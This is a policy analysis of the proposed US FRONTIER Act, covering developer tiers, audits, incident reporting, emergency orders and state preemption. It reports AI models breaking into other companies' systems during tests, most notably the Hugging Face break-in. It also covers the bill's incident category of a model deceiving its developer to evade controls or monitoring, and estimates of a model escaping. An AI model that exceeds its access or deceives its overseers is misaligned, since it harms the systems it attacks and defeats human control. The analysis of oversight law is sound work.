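No general federal law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and none was designed to let officials stop unsafe tests inside a company. Most state deadlines for reporting incidents would not have applied either, because nobody was hurt. But the Commerce Department still had the power to survey companies under the Defense Production Act, and it could have required every large developer to explain how it isolates its models during tests. The department has not announced such a survey.

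Federal securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose its material risks. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission can object if the disclosure is misleading, but it has no role in making the models safer.

A shortage of expertise probably mattered too. The federal testing center lost its director the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and it would have struggled to investigate several companies at once on its small budget. But the National Security Agency had more experts, and writing to a company to ask what happened requires few experts. The administration had also worsened the shortage by forcing out Collin Burns in April.

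Officials may instead have believed that the companies had dealt with the problems. That is the most plausible explanation for 2025, when both developers added safeguards before release. It also fits the first weeks after the Hugging Face attack, since the victim had contained it and OpenAI had promised repairs. It became less plausible as Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported incidents. By October the task force's leaders no longer believed it, since they were openly criticizing how companies handled incidents.

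The remaining factor is political will, and comparing June with the following months helps show where it was lacking. In June, Commerce took two Anthropic models away from their users three days after release because somebody might misuse them. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company, and officials announced no restriction. The White House's existing dispute with Anthropic probably doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic disclosed four break-ins of its own over the next six weeks and officials announced no new restriction on its models either. A government looking for excuses to punish the company would probably have used those disclosures.

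The kind of danger seems to explain the difference better. Officials already had agencies, laws and habits for dealing with foreign hackers who might use an American product. These were poorly suited to a model that breaks into a system by itself during a test. Export controls would not have helped much, because keeping foreigners away from a model does not stop it from escaping.

Officials did respond to the dangers developers disclosed. They tested models in private, persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and got six competing companies to promise outside audits. In October they published advice on containing AI agents and took on an early-warning system. They were much less willing to seek binding rules. The accord leaves room for laws later, but Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed it.

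## The FRONTIER Act and the trade between federal power and state law

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no general federal law required the company to tell the government. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which House members introduced that same month, probably would have required it. The bill would also let the commerce secretary stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or using it internally. In return, states would lose most of their power to write their own disclosure rules.

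### From a 269-page draft to a 74-page bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and then spent months looking for a Democrat to help him override those laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. According to Bullock, she wrote that Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model had persuaded her. The announcement also changed minds in the White House.

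They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary review. The draft is 269 pages long and covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits. It would also have given CAISI, the federal testing center, $100 million a year, about ten times its regular allocation, and turned it into a regulator outside NIST.

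In exchange, the draft would impose a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, so the ban would cover any law that a company could obey only by changing how it trains its models. That would almost certainly include a Texas law against building AI that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct, and possibly Idaho's safety rules for chatbots. He worried even more about blocking the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be greater.

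Bullock wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than drop it. He thought that serious regulation of frontier AI might become necessary within a few years, that only the federal government could carry it out, and that an agency could not build the expertise in a few months. He would have accepted a "one-to-one" trade in which Congress replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with federal rules on the same subjects.

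The July bill comes close to that. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. One sponsor, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said the break-in was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors cut the text to 74 pages and limited preemption to three subjects, but they left out the $100 million and the draft's whistleblower protection, and gave the preemption no end date.

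### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. Companies in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
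| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; send the government a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

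A company that breaks these rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Unlike the penalties in the state laws, this one also applies to the smallest frontier developers.

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to move up a tier. One that had spent $15 billion but earned only $40 million would have the lightest duties, although its model might be as dangerous as any other. A laboratory that does research for years before selling anything could easily be in this position. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them as training becomes cheaper.

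The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, checks only whether a company follows its own framework. The verification organization would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough protection to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Companies would pay these organizations themselves, which gives the organizations a reason to be lenient. Bullock predicts that without detailed rules, auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The bill tries to prevent this through licensing. An organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it loses its license if models it has approved turn out to lack adequate protection, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Fear of losing the license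 would have to be the main deterrent to leniency, because the bill also makes the organizations immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

A very large developer must answer the organization's recommendations in writing within 14 days and report to the Commerce Department within 30, but no provision clearly requires it to carry out the recommendations. Bullock criticized the June draft for the same gap. Commerce could partly close this gap by setting strict minimum requirements for the frameworks that large developers must follow, though a company might argue in court that this exceeded what Congress authorized.

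### What counts as an incident

The bill defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under the same conditions as in California's law

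Under California's law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill has no such condition, so it would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in and several of the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed afterward. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control," so a company could argue that a model which followed its instructions too aggressively in a misconfigured test was never out of control. Commerce should define the term by regulation before the first dispute.

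### Emergency orders

Bullock's list of the June draft's main provisions on catastrophic risk includes no power to stop a model. The July bill has one. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several steps:

- **Provisional order:** The secretary makes a preliminary determination and normally gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If there is no time, the secretary can skip this but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
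- **Hearing:** The company has 10 days to ask for one, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- **Final order:** The secretary issues a written finding with the facts behind it. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. The public gets to see it, with redactions.
- **Court review:** The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. No court can review a provisional order before then, except on constitutional grounds.

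A company that violates an order risks a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. For a company with $7 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is about half its daily revenue. Anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under this procedure, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could not have restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 without explaining why. He would have had to state his preliminary reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, describe any fix that would satisfy him, and tell Congress within three days.

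The bill would also limit officials' power by making emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could sue to block restrictions imposed any other way. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but officials could probably get around it by giving a different reason. In June, for example, Lutnick relied partly on the risk that foreign intelligence services would use Anthropic's technology, which need not involve a catastrophe.

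### A model whose alignment nobody can verify

Suppose a very large developer is about to release a new model. It writes in its system card that it cannot verify whether the model has the intended goals, but that it has seen no harm.

This is a catastrophic risk only if it meets the bill's definition, which closely follows California's and also covers a model that evades its developer's control. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it is foreseeable because developers write about it themselves. Whether it is material depends mostly on what the model can do. A weak chatbot with unknown goals could hardly cause a catastrophe. The missing evidence about the model's goals would matter much more if the same system card reported that it can break into well-defended networks.

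If the risk is material, the statement has several consequences:

- **Publication:** The company must publish the results of its risk assessments by the day of release. It can make redactions, but it must send the government a full copy.
- **The company's own framework:** As under the state laws, the release would be a violation if the framework rules it out.
- **Verification:** The licensed organization must judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Officials can order an extra assessment if they see a significant change in risk.

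The 72-hour reporting duty does not apply, because there has been no incident.

The verification organization would then have to weigh benefits against risks, which the developer's admission makes difficult. Suppose the organization expects the model to bring $20 billion in benefits and estimates that an escape would cost $1 trillion. If the probability of an escape is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. The developer has in effect said that it cannot tell these two cases apart. The wording favors caution, since safeguards must be adequate "to ensure" that benefits outweigh risks, and a company can hardly ensure this without some upper limit on the risk. But the organization also works with "anticipated" benefits and probabilities, so a confident guess might be enough.

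An emergency order is less likely. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the word "imminent" adds almost nothing, because any catastrophic risk that exists today is present. A court would probably read the definition more narrowly, because another section distinguishes models that merely lack adequate safeguards from those that lack them "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", and the literal reading would make that distinction nearly meaningless. On the narrower reading, a final order would need some evidence that a disaster was close, and the statement "we cannot verify this" would not provide it.

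A provisional order is easier to issue. The secretary needs only a preliminary determination, and the company could not get ordinary court review for up to 45 days. A secretary who took the admission seriously could therefore delay the release by about six weeks, perhaps long enough for an independent team to run more tests. But under the bill the secretary "may" issue an order and does not have to. Bullock doubts that the Commerce Department would make this work a priority under Lutnick, who has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. He still thinks the powers are worth creating now, in case officials later want to use them.

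### What states would give up

Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for the AI that state governments buy. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive some of the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules.

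The word "new" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that a state adopts after the bill becomes law. Under the second meaning, the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois might survive. The sponsors probably did not intend that, since they promised a uniform national standard, but courts would have to decide.

The trade is also slightly uneven. States would lose the power to require reports of safety incidents involving any AI model, while the federal reporting duty would cover only models above 10^26 operations. If thieves stole a smaller model's weights, the bill would not require its developer to report the theft, and a state could not require it through a rule aimed at AI developers.

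On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different approach called floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast explains that weaker state laws would give way, so the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline. As of 29 November, Trahan had published only a summary, not the full text, so it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective, or whether they would compare whole laws or single provisions. That choice would matter for a state law with tougher audits but lower penalties.

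### Objections from four directions

**Safety and consumer groups** mostly attacked the June draft for preempting too much. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in the group's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In July the sponsors partly addressed both criticisms by narrowing the preemption and adding emergency orders. The complaint about a ceiling still applies within the three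 areas, and Trahan's floor would address it.

State legislators have the most to lose, including some Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate after the Trump administration called it "unfixable" in a letter, and that Fiefia went on to unseat a sitting state senator. If Congress passed the July bill, Fiefia could not try again to impose disclosure duties on developers, whereas a federal floor would let him do so as long as his rules were stricter than the federal ones.

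**Technology companies** want a single national standard, but many would like a lighter one. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the bill, and the trade group CCIA was not among them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A federal floor, which states could exceed, would be worse for these companies. They would take on new federal duties and still have to follow every stricter state law, losing the main benefit that made federal regulation attractive. They might still prefer a floor to the present situation if the federal rules were good enough that states stopped adding their own, but they could not count on that.

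The White House set out its position in March 2026, before either text existed. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). It also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking agency (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would create a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write rules and license the verification organizations. Supporters could say that this respects the request because the Commerce Department already exists. The result is harder to describe as the "minimally burdensome" standard that Trump wanted.

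### Prospects after the midterms

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Trahan had said in June that "something needs to happen this year" (Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026)). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

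They will do so in a Congress that Democrats control, which probably helps the idea of federal regulation more than it helps this bill. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, and Bullock quotes it as saying the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. Democrats no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House, so those who wanted sweeping rules have less reason to give up state laws. Trahan's move to a federal floor, two weeks after the election, fits that change.

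On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a competing outline for AI safety legislation, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy is a Republican from Utah, so support for federal safety rules extends beyond Democrats and Trahan's cosponsors.

Public opinion favors regulation, at least in general terms. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. But Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes in November outside some local races and ballot measures, so politicians can apparently still ignore the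 issue without losing an election.

Both sides spent heavily to change that. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favors light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Transformer found that the industry's groups did poorly in the midterms and the pro-safety groups did well. Democrats won by wide margins nearly everywhere, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered. Still, members of Congress who vote for safety rules now have less reason to fear the industry's spending.

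Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. A bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and then Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Either route requires Republican votes. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued in June that Republicans likewise could not displace state laws without Democrats.

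Trump has asked for "one Federal Standard" since November 2025, so preemption is the obvious thing to offer him for signing the bill. Trahan's federal floor would remove most of that preemption. Democrats could put her version into a bill he would find hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill, or return to the July text and accept that states will lose some powers. He is more likely to sign the July text, but it may now be hard to pass in a Democratic House.
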